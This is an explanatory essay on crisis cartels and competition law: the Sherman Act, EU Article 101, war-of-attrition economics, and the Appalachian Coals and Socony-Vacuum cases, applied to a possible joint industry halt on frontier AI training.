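# Crisis cartels, agreed capacity cuts and the legality of a joint halt on frontier AI training

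## What a crisis cartel is and how competition law judges agreements between rivals

A crisis cartel is an agreement among competitors to limit output, capacity or prices, which its members justify by pointing to distress or overcapacity in their industry. Kokkoris, in *Should Crisis Cartels Exist amid Crises?*, expects such agreements in industries where plant is durable and specialised and demand has fallen. A steelworks can make little except steel, so its owner tends to keep it running at a loss and hope that a competitor closes first. After a few years of losses, the owners have a strong reason to discuss an agreement.

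*Crisis Cartels* (Vitzilaiou, 2011) explains that economists use the term for two different situations. Firms may collude during a slump without anyone's permission, or a government may permit the cartel or even set it up. Examples go back to nineteenth-century Germany and include the United States in the Great Depression and Japan after the Second World War. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, normally forbids such agreements between rivals, and much of the history of crisis cartels consists of requests for an exception. A new kind of request arose in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies publicly discussed jointly slowing their work for safety and subscribers sued them for it, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

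A small Greek case has most of the usual features of a crisis cartel. In late 2008 the country's five strongest fish-farming companies had more sea bream than they could sell at or above cost, which they blamed on poor production planning and the financial crisis. They drew up a six-month memorandum under which a committee of their managers would decide each week how much fish each company sold and what price range it aimed for, until prices rose back to average cost. They sent the memorandum to the Hellenic Competition Commission for clearance, with the support of the responsible minister. The commission investigated, found an infringement and fined the five companies a total of €677,885. Vitzilaiou, who represented one of them, argues that rulings like this are too rigid for a deep recession.

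### Price, output and capacity

Rivals in trouble can agree to limit price, output or capacity. A price agreement sets what buyers pay, or a minimum price. An output agreement keeps every plant but temporarily restricts how much each firm makes or sells, usually through quotas. Buyers then compete for a smaller quantity and the price rises, even if the firms never discussed prices. A capacity agreement takes plants out of use, often with the firms that stay paying the firms that leave. After that, each remaining firm can still undercut the others and run its remaining plants at full capacity, which a quota would prevent.

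The Greek companies limited prices and current sales, but their memorandum did not provide for closing any farms. *Crisis Cartels* (van de Walle de Ghelcke, 2012), a conference talk, places such arrangements on a spectrum from the "pure restructuring agreement" to the "hardcore cartel", which covers prices. In a pure restructuring agreement, firms holding most of the market cut only capacity, for a limited time, to deal with a lasting surplus. In practice, firms may add quotas to a closure plan to stop the remaining producers from expanding, and a deep enough capacity cut reduces output even without quotas.

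The word "overcapacity" also covers two conditions, cyclical and structural. Cyclical overcapacity is caused by a temporary fall in demand and disappears when demand recovers. For example, an industry that can make 100 million tonnes a year might sell 90 million in a normal year. If a recession cuts sales to 70 million for two years, the extra 20 million tonnes of idle capacity are cyclical. If a cheaper substitute instead cuts normal sales to 60 million, the overcapacity is structural, because most of the idle plant will never run again, even in a good year.

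The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has a working definition of the structural kind, which van de Walle de Ghelcke quotes. Over a prolonged period, all the firms concerned must have suffered a significant fall in their use of capacity, with lower output and substantial operating losses, and the available information must show no lasting improvement in the medium term. The last requirement is the weakest part of the test because it is a forecast, and at the bottom of a slump, temporary and lasting declines look much alike to the firms involved.

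The case for a crisis cartel depends largely on whether market forces are likely to remove the excess capacity without one. The economics consultancy Oxera (2018) reports the Commission's general view that market forces should remove unnecessary capacity, and that only structural overcapacity might justify joint action. Vitzilaiou objects that in a crisis as severe as Greece's, nobody can presume that market forces will clear even a cyclical surplus. That is a fair point about the speed of recovery, but it is weaker support for weekly price targets as the remedy.

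### The United States

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890, still governs agreements between competitors. It bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce" among the states or with foreign nations. The offence requires an agreement, so a firm that decides alone to cut production or delay building a factory does not breach Section 1, even if its customers wanted the extra supply.

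The Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints, according to a guide to the law from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. If courts read the word "every" literally, even an ordinary business partnership would be illegal, since partners stop competing with each other. Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

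The per se rule makes some agreements illegal without any inquiry into their reasons or effects. It covers a small group of restraints that, in the words of the Supreme Court case *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018), "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". These are typically only horizontal agreements, meaning agreements between firms that compete at the same level of a market. The legal handbook chapter *Concerted Actions* says that in price-fixing cases the court does not examine the effect on competition, whether the prices were reasonable or what the parties intended, although intent does matter in a criminal case.

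The FTC warns that an agreement between rivals to make or sell less is as illegal as an agreement to fix prices, because reducing supply raises prices. Its example is a group of competing oil importers who agreed to stop importing lubricants into Puerto Rico. Their immediate aim was political, to get the legislature to repeal an environmental deposit fee on lubricants, but the FTC still challenged the agreement.

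Other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The court examines the market, the parties' power in it and the restraint's actual effects. Usually, the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants must then offer a procompetitive justification, for instance that their joint venture offers a product neither could have made alone. The plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. These cases require economists and documents and often take years, and plaintiffs frequently fail at the first step. Lawyers therefore fight hard over which of the two rules applies, because that choice often decides the case.

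A breach of Section 1 is a crime. In 1890 it was a misdemeanor with a maximum fine of $5,000, according to Collins's *The Sherman Act*. It is now a felony. A corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. A separate federal statute allows higher fines, up to twice the gain or loss from the offence. The Department of Justice brings the prosecutions, in practice only against plain cartels. According to the US contribution to the OECD's *Crisis Cartels* (2011), the department filed 60 criminal antitrust cases in the fiscal year ending in September 2010. Courts sent 76% of the individuals they sentenced to prison, and the average sentence was 30 months.

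Private lawsuits can be as dangerous to a cartel as prosecution. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times the damage, plus attorney's fees. If a cartel overcharged its customers by $50 million, they can claim $150 million, and each cartel member is liable for the whole sum. Customers with small individual losses can sue together in a class action. The AI subscribers' suit is a proposed class action, and the subscribers did not need a government agency to find a violation before they filed it.

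### The European Union

The corresponding rule in Europe is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which appears as Article 85 or 81 in older documents. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations and looser "concerted practices" if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its listed examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which is broader than output in the everyday sense.

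The phrase "object or effect" gives an authority two ways to show that an agreement restricts competition. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that the authority need not prove its effects under Article 101(1), though it must still read the agreement's terms and aims in their economic and legal setting. To show a restriction by effect, the authority must also compare competition in the market with what it would have been without the agreement.

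The Greek fish farmers lost at the "object" stage. They argued that they had set only target prices, not fixed ones, and had limited sales of existing fish, not future production. The Greek authority answered that both terms would restrict competition by object even on the companies' own reading. It also held that a sincere wish to deal with a crisis is irrelevant at this stage, since an agreement can restrict competition by object while also serving other purposes. Agreements that cover only capacity can also restrict competition by object, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2008 in a case about Irish beef processors.

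At this point European law parts company with the American per se rule. An agreement that restricts competition by object can still, in principle, earn an exemption under Article 101(3). It must meet four conditions, all of them together:

1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It allows consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
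3. It imposes on the firms no restriction that is not indispensable to those aims.
4. It does not give the firms the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) puts the burden of proof on the firms. The fish farmers argued that their agreement was short and that, if it kept more companies alive, consumers would have more choice afterwards. The Greek authority found too little evidence for any of this and thought the plan mainly protected the companies themselves. It added that the plan sought to steady or raise prices at once and offered no lasting reorganisation of the industry, and that swapping price and sales figures every week was not necessary for any efficiency. More generally, Oxera's *Crisis cartels* (2021) reports the European Commission's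 position that even long-term structural overcapacity will rarely satisfy Article 101(3).

Under the same regulation, the Commission can fine each participant up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year, and must take account of the gravity and duration of the infringement. Because the cap is based on total turnover, a large company with one small cartelised product can face a fine that is very large relative to that product's sales. These fines are not criminal and the Commission cannot imprison anyone, though some member states have their own criminal offences. Victims can sue in national courts, where EU law entitles them to full compensation but not triple damages.

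The regulation also replaced the exemption procedure that applied in the older cases. From 1962, companies that wanted an exemption notified their agreement to the Commission, which alone could grant one. Regulation 1/2003 abolished that system from 1 May 2004, and pending notifications lapsed. An agreement that meets the four conditions is now lawful with "no prior decision to that effect being required", and one that fails them is unlawful from the start. National authorities and courts can also apply the conditions. Firms must therefore assess their own agreements in good faith, according to EUbusiness. The Commission can still declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, but only on its own initiative and where the public interest requires it. The change saves paperwork for ordinary cooperation, but rivals who want to cut capacity together lose the most useful part of the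 old system, which was the chance to get binding approval before they acted.

### Training runs and the joint halt

A frontier training run is the computation that produces a new AI model at or beyond the level of the best existing ones. The model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts little by little, first using enormous quantities of text and other data and then using practice tasks. This takes many thousands of specialised chips, which may run for months, and the developer has to commit the chips, electricity and money in advance. The amount of computation can be measured well enough to use in legislation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer sells the finished model as a product, charging by subscription or by use.

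A joint halt is an agreement among competing AI developers to stop or limit frontier training runs for a time. It looks like an agreement to limit output, because rivals promise one another to make less than they otherwise would, and their customers wait longer for better models. It would set no price, and the companies could keep selling their existing models, so it is probably most like the older cartels that limited capacity. A training run is an investment that determines what a developer can sell next year. The exact label may matter less in Europe, since the treaty's list names technical development and investment alongside production. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, presented antitrust experts with two positions, one of which was that agreements between rivals to slow innovation carry "obvious antitrust risk regardless of motive".

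The motive still sets a joint halt apart from a crisis cartel. Steelmakers and fish farmers asked for relief from their own losses, while AI developers would cite a danger to everyone else. Would courts and competition authorities judge both kinds of agreement by the same rules?

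## Why overbuilt industries shrink slowly and what an agreed cut does

Companies that ask for a crisis cartel usually argue that competition closes surplus plants too slowly. Some theory supports this argument. When a firm closes a plant, its rivals pick up the customers and may also get a better price, while the firm itself only stops losing money. Every firm therefore wants capacity to fall but would rather a rival cut it.

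*Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2013) gives the example of two American bookshop chains, Borders and Barnes & Noble, which faced severe competition from online sellers from the early 2000s. Borders lost money from 2006 until it went bankrupt in 2011, yet it still had 511 superstores in 2009, down from 528 in 2005. When it finally closed shops, Credit Suisse expected Barnes & Noble to take more than half of the business this freed up.

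### Waiting for the other firm to leave

Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which each firm loses money while waiting for a rival to leave first. *Declining markets* (Phlips, 1998) traces the original model to John Maynard Smith in 1974.

Suppose two identical firms share a market with room for only one. Each loses 10 a month while both stay. Once one leaves, the survivor's future profits are worth 100, and the other gets nothing. For simplicity, assume that money later is worth as much as money now.

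A firm would stay if it expected its rival to leave next week, but would leave today if it expected its rival to stay forever. In the symmetric equilibrium, neither can predict when the other will leave, and each is indifferent between leaving and waiting. Waiting costs 10 a month, so the rival must leave at a rate of 0.1 a month for the expected gain from the prize of 100 to match that cost (0.1 × 100 = 10). Since either firm might leave, the combined exit rate is 0.2 a month and the first exit takes 5 months on average. Over that time the firms together lose 2 × 10 × 5 = 100, the entire value of the prize. Each firm pays 50 on average for an even chance of winning 100.

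Both firms would do much better with a contract. If one paid the other 50 to leave on the first day, each would end up 50 ahead instead of breaking even. This is the basic appeal of an agreed closure to the firms. But the prize may come largely from the higher prices a sole supplier can charge, in which case customers are paying for the settlement.

The simple model has other equilibria too. If everybody believes that firm A will never leave, firm B should leave immediately, and nobody loses anything. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, got a single prediction by assuming that each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and that a firm may have costs so low that it would stay forever whatever its rival did. As the months pass and its rival stays, a firm concludes that the rival's costs are probably low, and eventually gives up. If the firms are otherwise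 alike, the one with the higher costs leaves first, so the months of losses have some use in sorting the weaker firm from the stronger one.

### Why large firms may shrink first

Size can upset that sorting. In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) studied firms with the same unit costs but different market shares in an industry where demand keeps shrinking. They assumed that a firm must either run its whole plant or close it, and found that in equilibrium the largest firm leaves first.

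The argument works backwards from the end of the industry. In one example, a large plant costs 300 a year to maintain and a small one costs 100. Demand will eventually fall so far that even a sole supplier earns only 200 a year before upkeep. The small plant could still make money alone at that point but the large one could not, so the large firm will certainly have left by then. Shortly before that date, the small firm will accept losses because it knows its rival must soon leave. The large firm knows this, so it has no reason to wait. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so the large firm leaves as soon as it starts losing money in competition with the small one.

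Large plants often have lower unit costs, and a big enough cost advantage reverses the result. In Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples, however, the advantage had to be surprisingly large, so an industry could lose a fairly efficient big plant and keep a less efficient small one.

When firms can close part of their capacity, as many can, the burden still falls on the large ones. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1990), in *The Devolution of Declining Industries*, found that large firms cut first and continue until they have shrunk to the size of their smaller rivals. They do so because a higher price is worth more to a firm with more to sell. Suppose that withdrawing one tonne from the market raises the price by 1 and that each tonne earns a margin of 20. A firm that sells 60 tonnes loses 20 by withdrawing one but gains 59 on the tonnes it still sells. A firm that sells 20 tonnes also loses 20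 but gains only 19, so it does not cut its output.

The evidence on which plants close first is mixed. Lieberman (1990) examined 30 chemical products in *Exit from Declining Industries* and found that small plants closed more often and that most of the firms that left were small. Among plants of the same size, though, large firms with several plants were more likely to close one. Costs and size both seem to matter, and we cannot predict from theory alone which plant will close first.

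### How industries have shrunk without an agreement

Takahashi's cinema study is an unusually careful attempt to measure the delay. Television spread across the United States at different speeds in the early 1950s and took audiences away from cinemas. Almost every cinema had a single screen and mostly fixed costs, so its owner could close it but not shrink it. The data cover 9,768 cinemas in 2,606 counties that each had ten or fewer in 1949. By 1955, 1,836 of the cinemas had closed.

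Takahashi estimated a version of Fudenberg and Tirole's model with more than two firms. Counties with only one cinema indicated how quickly television alone drove owners out, and the number of cinemas in each county in 1949 indicated how much rivals reduced one another's profits. Takahashi then calculated when cinemas would have closed if a single planner had timed the closures to maximise the industry's total profit. In both the working paper and the published version (Takahashi 2015), cinemas closed 2.7 years later than that on average. In the working paper, the delay cost cinemas 4.9% of their profits in the median county.

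The 2.7-year delay gives only limited support for crisis cartels, because a cinema cartel would mostly have closed businesses that were still viable. Takahashi attributes just 3.7% of the delay, about five weeks, to owners who were losing money in the hope of outlasting a rival whose costs they could not see. The other 96.3% arose because each owner ignored the gain that an exit would bring to rivals, so a cinema that still covered its costs stayed open even where the industry as a whole would have earned more without it. Takahashi notes that filmgoers may have benefited from the wider choice during the delay.

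The standoff can last longer in some conditions. When Takahashi simulated the same markets with television ownership frozen at its initial level, the delay from hidden costs rose from about five weeks to more than a year. Firms have more reason to hold out when they expect the survivor to have a long future. Van de Walle de Ghelcke, in the conference talk on restructuring agreements, adds that such contests are more likely where exit is costly and the firms are evenly matched, since no firm fights without a reasonable chance of winning. That description fits steelworks better than small-town cinemas.

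Some heavy industries have nonetheless cut a lot of capacity without any agreement. Frankena and Pautler, in a 1985 staff report for the FTC, describe the American producers of synthetic soda ash, an industrial chemical. Competition from natural soda ash mined in Wyoming and the rising cost of pollution control made their process uneconomic. In 1967 six companies ran ten plants. By the end of 1978 one producer remained, and capacity had fallen from 5.4 million to 1 million short tons, apparently without any mergers. Many of the plants dated from 1910 to 1930, which probably made closing them easier because most owners faced no large write-off. Rayon producers also cut capacity, from 800 million to 650 million pounds between 1966 and 1978, again mainly through individual closures. Neither history shows whether the plants closed as early as they should have.

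### What an agreed cut does to buyers

An example shows who gains and who loses when an industry closes plants together. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the quantity bought each year. The industry has five plants, each able to make 20 units a year at a cost of 20 per unit. Assume that competition keeps the price at unit cost as long as the plants can meet demand at that price.

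At a price of 20, buyers want 80 units, so 20 of the industry's 100 units of capacity stand idle. Closing one plant removes the idle capacity and leaves the price at 20, so buyers are unaffected. The industry saves the plant's fixed costs, such as rent, insurance and maintenance, which stop when the plant closes.

Closing a second plant, by contrast, leaves three that can make only 60 units, and the price rises to 40. Buyers pay 20 more for each of the 60 units they still get, which transfers 1,200 to the producers. They also go without 20 units that were worth on average 10 more to them than the old price, a loss of 200 that nobody else gains. Buyers are 1,400 worse off in total, and total welfare rises only if the second plant's fixed cost exceeds 200.

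To show the producers' incentives, we assume each plant has a fixed cost of 300 a year. In the table below, consumer surplus is what the units are worth to buyers minus what buyers pay.

| Plants open | Price | Consumer surplus | Producers' profit after fixed costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3,200 | −1,500 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 20 | 3,200 | −1,200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 1,800 | 300 | 2,100 |
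| 2 | 60 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 |

The total is highest with three plants, so at this fixed cost the second closure is worthwhile even though buyers lose from it. If each plant has a different owner, competition should eventually leave three plants too, because each owner loses 300 a year with four open and earns 100 with three. An agreement would bring the closure forward. Each year gained would add 100 to the combined total for owners and buyers, but buyers alone would lose 1,400.

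However, the owners would have no reason to stop at three plants. Closing a third plant would leave two, which make exactly the output a monopolist would choose, and would raise the owners' joint profit from 300 to 1,000. No single owner would close a profitable plant without compensation, so this step requires an agreement. Buyers lose 1,000, and the combined total for owners and buyers falls by 300.

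An authority that wanted to allow the second closure and forbid the third would need to know the plants' fixed costs. The owners know those costs much better than the authority does, and they gain by overstating them.

### The case for closing plants together

Coordination may speed up closures, but Kokkoris puts more weight on how it affects which plants close. After the oil shock of the late 1970s, European industries with structural overcapacity had to cut back, and the capacity they cut was not necessarily the least efficient. Firms that plan closures together could compare plants and shut the least efficient one, even if its owner has enough cash to keep it open for years. The remaining plants could then run closer to full capacity and spread their fixed costs over more units.

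A joint plan could also spread redundancies over time. If two factories in the same town are likely to close, their owners could schedule the closures a year apart, so that fewer people look for work at once. Frankena and Pautler accept that workers with specialised skills may deserve help but think that governments should provide it directly, through retraining or income support. They argue that relaxing antitrust law might only subsidise the owners, who would probably invest the money in more profitable industries.

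Vitzilaiou warns that firms selling below cost for years during a crisis may stop investing and doing research, which may later hurt the buyers who enjoyed the very low prices. This argument is plausible where the industry has a future, but weaker where demand is falling for good, because buyers then need less new investment.

### The case against

Coordination may also close the wrong plants. Every owner would prefer a rival's plant to go, and the easiest compromise is for everyone to cut by the same percentage, which idles good capacity along with bad. Paying firms to leave works better in principle, because the owner with the highest costs gives up the least by leaving and should accept the smallest payment. But once owners expect such payments, they have a reason to keep a worn-out plant open until somebody buys it out, which delays the exit that the agreement was meant to speed up.

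The collusion may also outlast the surplus. To plan closures, rivals have to discuss their costs, capacity and forecasts, and they keep that knowledge afterwards. Frankena and Pautler warn that firms in a dying industry may be able to raise prices with little fear of attracting new competitors, because few investors build plants there. In their reading, Japan's legal cartels did little to speed up exit beyond what the firms already wanted, while prices rose substantially in the concentrated industries.

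Agreements to close plants may even hold a cartel together better than price agreements do. Oxera points out that falling demand makes a price agreement harder to maintain, because members cannot easily tell whether a lower price comes from cheating or from the market. Members can more easily check whether a rival has demolished its factory.

Critics also argue that mergers would achieve the same result. A company that owns two half-empty plants receives the whole benefit of closing one, so it has less reason to wait. Nishiwaki, in *Horizontal mergers and divestment dynamics in a sunset industry*, studied Japanese cement producers and found that merged firms tended to cut capacity more actively. Total welfare rose, although consumers lost, much as in the move from four plants to three. Mergers do not always lead to closures, however. According to the FTC report, no plant closed when the American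 steelmakers Wheeling and Pittsburgh merged in 1968. Vitzilaiou objects that a merger removes a competitor permanently, whereas a crisis agreement can expire.

Bankruptcy needs no one's approval, but it is more likely to remove a plant's owner than to close the plant. Someone who buys a bankrupt factory cheaply starts without its old debts and may keep it running. A government can instead pay for closures, which van de Walle de Ghelcke lists among the less restrictive alternatives to an agreement. Vitzilaiou replies that a state in a deep recession, as Greece was, may not have the money.

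Frankena and Pautler advised against a special antitrust exemption for mergers in declining industries. They thought it would mainly allow deals that raised prices without saving costs, since existing law already took real savings into account. This objection is stronger for a cartel, whose members keep separate plants and overheads and may save little beyond the fixed costs of the capacity they close.

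### When firms outside the agreement expand

All of this assumes that the members control the whole supply. In the example, three plants are open after the second closure and the price is 40. If a foreign producer can also supply the market at a unit cost of 20, it will sell the missing 20 units and the price will fall back to 20. Buyers then lose nothing, but the members have given up a quarter of their sales, and their only gain is the fixed cost they saved.

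If the outsider's unit cost is 30, the price settles at 30 and the outsider sells 10 units. Consumers lose 750 instead of 1,400, and the members gain 600 instead of 1,200. The remaining 150 is waste: 50 from lost sales and 100 from replacing 10 units that cost 20 each with units that cost 30. Outsiders reduce consumers' losses, but they also shift production to wherever the agreement does not apply, even if costs are higher there.

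Frankena and Pautler make a similar point about mergers. If American firms merge to raise prices and cut output, they lose more sales to foreign rivals, so the policy weakens the industry it was supposed to help. A joint halt on AI training would have the same weakness if capable developers stayed outside it, since they could keep training and win customers from those that had stopped.

Members can respond by bringing more of the market into the agreement, which makes it more effective and also more dangerous for buyers. If the producers outside the agreement are abroad and will not join, the members' remaining option is to ask their government to restrict imports.

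## Hard times as a defence in Appalachian Coals and Socony-Vacuum

In the early 1930s, American coal producers tried to cope with surplus capacity by selling their coal together, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the plan in *Appalachian Coals v. United States* (1933). A few years later, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline, and the Court upheld criminal convictions for that plan in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). *Socony-Vacuum* is the main reason an American cartel cannot defend itself by pointing to hard times in its industry.

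### The coal producers' selling agency

American soft-coal mines expanded during the First World War. By the early 1930s they could produce more than 700 million tons a year, while demand was below 500 million. Customers were switching to oil, natural gas and water power, and those who still used coal needed less of it. Railways, for instance, burned 164 pounds of coal per thousand ton-miles of freight in 1919 but only 125 pounds in 1929. Much of the overcapacity was therefore structural. Many companies went bankrupt, and miners worked fewer days for lower wages.

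The way mines produced coal pushed prices down further. Most customers wanted one size, but a mine could not dig one size without also producing others. Few mines had storage, so the unsold sizes filled railway wagons until the owner sent them off without a buyer. The railway charged for each day the wagons stood full after they arrived, so the owner soon accepted almost any price. The trade called this "distress coal". Some producers also let several dealers offer the same coal at once, which made supply look larger than it was.

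In December 1931 a group of southern coal producers set up a joint selling agency, Appalachian Coals, Inc. Its 137 members, in Virginia, West Virginia, Kentucky and Tennessee, owned all the shares and gave it the exclusive right to sell nearly all the coal they mined in the area. A board of the agency's officers would set prices. The agency would earn a 10% commission, out of which it would pay 8% to subagents. If it could not sell everything, it would divide the available orders among the members as their contracts specified.

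The producers told the Department of Justice about the plan before they started. The department objected and sued for an injunction, which a three-judge court granted in October 1932. Parker's opinion in *United States v. Appalachian Coals* (1932) gave the members' share of 1929 production under four definitions. Two of them exclude captive mines, which mainly supply their own owners, such as steel companies.

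| Coal counted | Total, million tons | Members' share |
|---|---|---|
| All soft coal east of the Mississippi | 484.8 | 12% |
| Appalachian territory and its immediate surroundings | 107.0 | 54% |
| The same area without captive mines | 90.6 | 64% |
| Appalachian territory alone, without captive mines | 78.6 | 74% |

None of these shares measures the agency's power very well, because the producers sold little of their coal where they mined it. Most went to the industrial states north of the Ohio River, where it competed with coal from other fields that cost 35 to 50 cents a ton less to transport. Parker's figures for rail shipments cover coal from the territory and its surroundings, including coal from mines outside the agency. This coal made up 96% of shipments into South Carolina and 73% into southern Michigan, but only 35% into Ohio and 9% of the coal shipped through the ports to New York.

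### Why Hughes allowed it

Parker accepted that the producers had acted openly and that the industry's condition was "deplorable". But under the plan the producers would stop competing with one another on price, and one agency would set all their prices and handle so much coal that market prices were bound to change. Parker considered these effects "the very crux of the plan", so its other benefits could not make it lawful.

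The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in March 1933, with only Justice McReynolds dissenting. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that an agreement does not break the law merely because the parties stop competing with each other. A court must examine the agreement's intent and its effect in the industry's actual conditions, which is essentially the rule of reason.

Hughes found that the defendants were honestly trying to end wasteful practices such as shipping unsold coal. The industry's distress helped to show that this purpose was genuine. Distress was not a complete defence even in 1933, since Hughes wrote that the industry's state "would not justify any attempt unduly to restrain competition".

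The agency's effect on prices depended on the producers outside it, who were in the same position as the foreign producer with equally low costs in the earlier example. Other operators in the Appalachian region could mine 82.7 million tons a year, almost as much as the members' 86.6 million. Owners of closed mines could reopen them at short notice, and much undeveloped coal land lay close to existing railways. The coal buyer for the Louisville & Nashville Railroad testified that the idea of the agency dictating a price sounded "like a joke". Several other large customers also supported the plan, and the government offered no opposing opinion on prices.

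That comparison holds only if the outsiders stay independent. The producers expected other coalfields to set up their own agencies, and the evidence suggested that each would control at least 70% of its district's output if the Appalachian plan survived in court. Much of the capacity that was supposed to keep the Appalachian agency in check could then have belonged to other agencies. In what is probably the weakest part of the opinion, Hughes relied on testimony that substantial competition would remain, and on the absence of any agreement among the future agencies to fix prices or divide territory.

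Hughes also compared the agency with a merger, arguing that if the 137 producers could lawfully have combined their mines in one company, the law should not punish them for choosing a looser arrangement. Parker had concluded the opposite, reasoning that the law tolerates the loss of competition inside a normal company because it is a by-product of building the business. Neither judge discussed how the two arrangements differed in their effect on surplus capacity. A single owner would have had a reason to close the worst mines, while each member of the agency would have kept its own.

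The agency would not have closed any mines. The producers believed that limiting production would be illegal and ineffective, and Hughes wrote that they sought "not to limit, but rather to facilitate production". Fisher and James (1955), in *Efforts to Regulate the Bituminous Coal Industry prior to 1937*, still describe the sharing of orders as a form of production control. That description is reasonable, because members could sell only through the agency, and a mine that dug more coal in a slack month would not have received more orders. But the Supreme Court neither considered nor approved an agreed capacity reduction.

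The agency had not started operating when the case reached the Supreme Court, so both courts had to predict what it would do. Hughes therefore told the lower court to dismiss the case but let the government return if the plan harmed competition in practice. According to Fisher and James, the agency began work only a few months before a federal code for the coal industry took effect in 1933, and then operated largely under government price programmes. They conclude that nobody can say whether it would have achieved its aims in other circumstances.

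### Buying up distress gasoline

The oil industry had a similar problem. Independent refiners in the south-central oilfields often had too little storage and too few regular customers, so they sold their surplus gasoline on the spot market for whatever it would bring that day. This "distress" gasoline affected the price of much larger quantities, because the big oil companies' contracts with jobbers, the wholesalers who supplied filling stations, tied prices to the spot price.

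From early 1935 the big companies organised buying programmes. They regularly surveyed the independent refiners' surplus and matched each refiner with a large company, its "dancing partner", which would buy the surplus at the going market price. The companies did not need to agree on a particular price. They could store the surplus or sell it through their own outlets, so the refiners no longer had to undercut one another to get rid of it.

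Buying distress gasoline could be profitable for the big companies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they sell 100 million gallons a month under contracts tied to the spot price, and that they buy 2 million gallons of distress gasoline at 4 cents a gallon, for $80,000. If the purchases raise the spot price by half a cent, their contract sales bring in an extra $500,000 a month. They can also sell the 2 million gallons later.

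The government prosecuted the companies and some of their executives under Section 1, and a Wisconsin jury convicted them. An appeals court set the convictions aside, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored them in May 1940 by five votes to two. Hughes did not take part. Justice William Douglas's opinion treated the programmes as price-fixing because the companies had taken supply off the market to raise and steady prices. It did not matter that the companies paid market prices, that some competition remained on the spot market, or that other causes, such as state limits on oil production, had also helped to raise prices.

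### Competitive evils and official encouragement

The oil companies argued that they had only removed a "competitive evil", much as the coal producers had. The appeals court thought this could make the programmes reasonable. Justice Douglas answered that the *Sherman Act* has "one uniform rule applicable to all industries alike" for price-fixing. A defendant could not avoid that rule by proving that competition had been ruinous or that the resulting prices were fair. He also held that the trial judge was right to refuse evidence that gasoline prices never rose above a competitive level.

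Douglas feared that any other rule would turn every price-fixing trial into an argument about whether the prices were reasonable. Almost every cartel can describe the competition it ended as destructive, and a price that is reasonable this year may be too high next year if costs fall. A court that accepted the excuse would have to keep checking the cartel's prices, as a regulator does, and Douglas thought Congress had not given judges that job.

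Under the *Socony* rule, judges do not have to conduct the inquiry into fixed costs that the earlier example of five plants called for, because the rule rejects the justification in every price-fixing case. It will therefore sometimes condemn an agreement that would have saved more than it cost buyers. Douglas did not deny this. The case for the rule is that courts would make more and worse mistakes if they tried to identify the useful cartels.

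The companies also said that federal officials had known about their efforts and encouraged them. This argument was more sympathetic because the government had itself been trying to raise oil prices. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, industries could write codes of conduct that were exempt from the antitrust laws, and there was a code for oil. But an agreement was exempt only if it went through the code procedure and received the President's approval, and the buying programmes had not done so. Douglas held that knowledge, acquiescence or tacit approval by government employees was no substitute for this formal approval, even if the programmes served the aims of the act.

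Formal approval would not have protected the companies for long either. The Supreme Court struck down the code system in May 1935, and the buying continued. According to Douglas, a practice that had been exempt became illegal if the firms continued it after the exemption ended.

In Socony-Vacuum, the companies' claim that they had acted with the government's approval even hurt them at trial. Prosecutors told the jury that the highest officials in the government wanted a conviction, which would normally be improper. The Supreme Court let the convictions stand, partly because the defendants had made that claim.

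### Footnote 59

The most far-reaching statement in *Socony* is in a footnote. At trial, the government proved that the programmes helped to raise prices in the Midwest. It needed that proof partly to show that the Wisconsin court could hear the case, since the companies had made their plans elsewhere and the link to Wisconsin was the sale of gasoline there at the higher prices.

In footnote 59, Douglas explained that the offence requires much less. A conspiracy to fix prices breaks Section 1 even if the conspirators take no step to carry it out, lack the means to succeed, and cover only part of the trade in a product. He wrote that all price-fixing agreements are illegal because each one threatens, or could threaten, the economy's "central nervous system".

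These remarks went further than the case required, since the oil companies had carried out their plan and prices had risen. But they make market power irrelevant to guilt. Firms with a tiny share of a market can commit the offence as soon as they agree, and prosecutors do not have to define the market or prove that anyone paid more.

One of Hughes's main reasons for allowing the coal agency was that it could not control market prices. Under footnote 59 of Socony-Vacuum, that would not be a defence if the members' purpose was to fix prices, so the plan's legality would depend entirely on its purpose.

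### Can both decisions be right?

Douglas distinguished *Appalachian Coals* rather than overruling it. He described the coal plan as a response to harmful trade practices, above all distress coal, and called its effect on prices "not only wholly incidental but also highly conjectural". The oil programmes, by contrast, were meant to raise prices across a whole region, and they had helped to do so.

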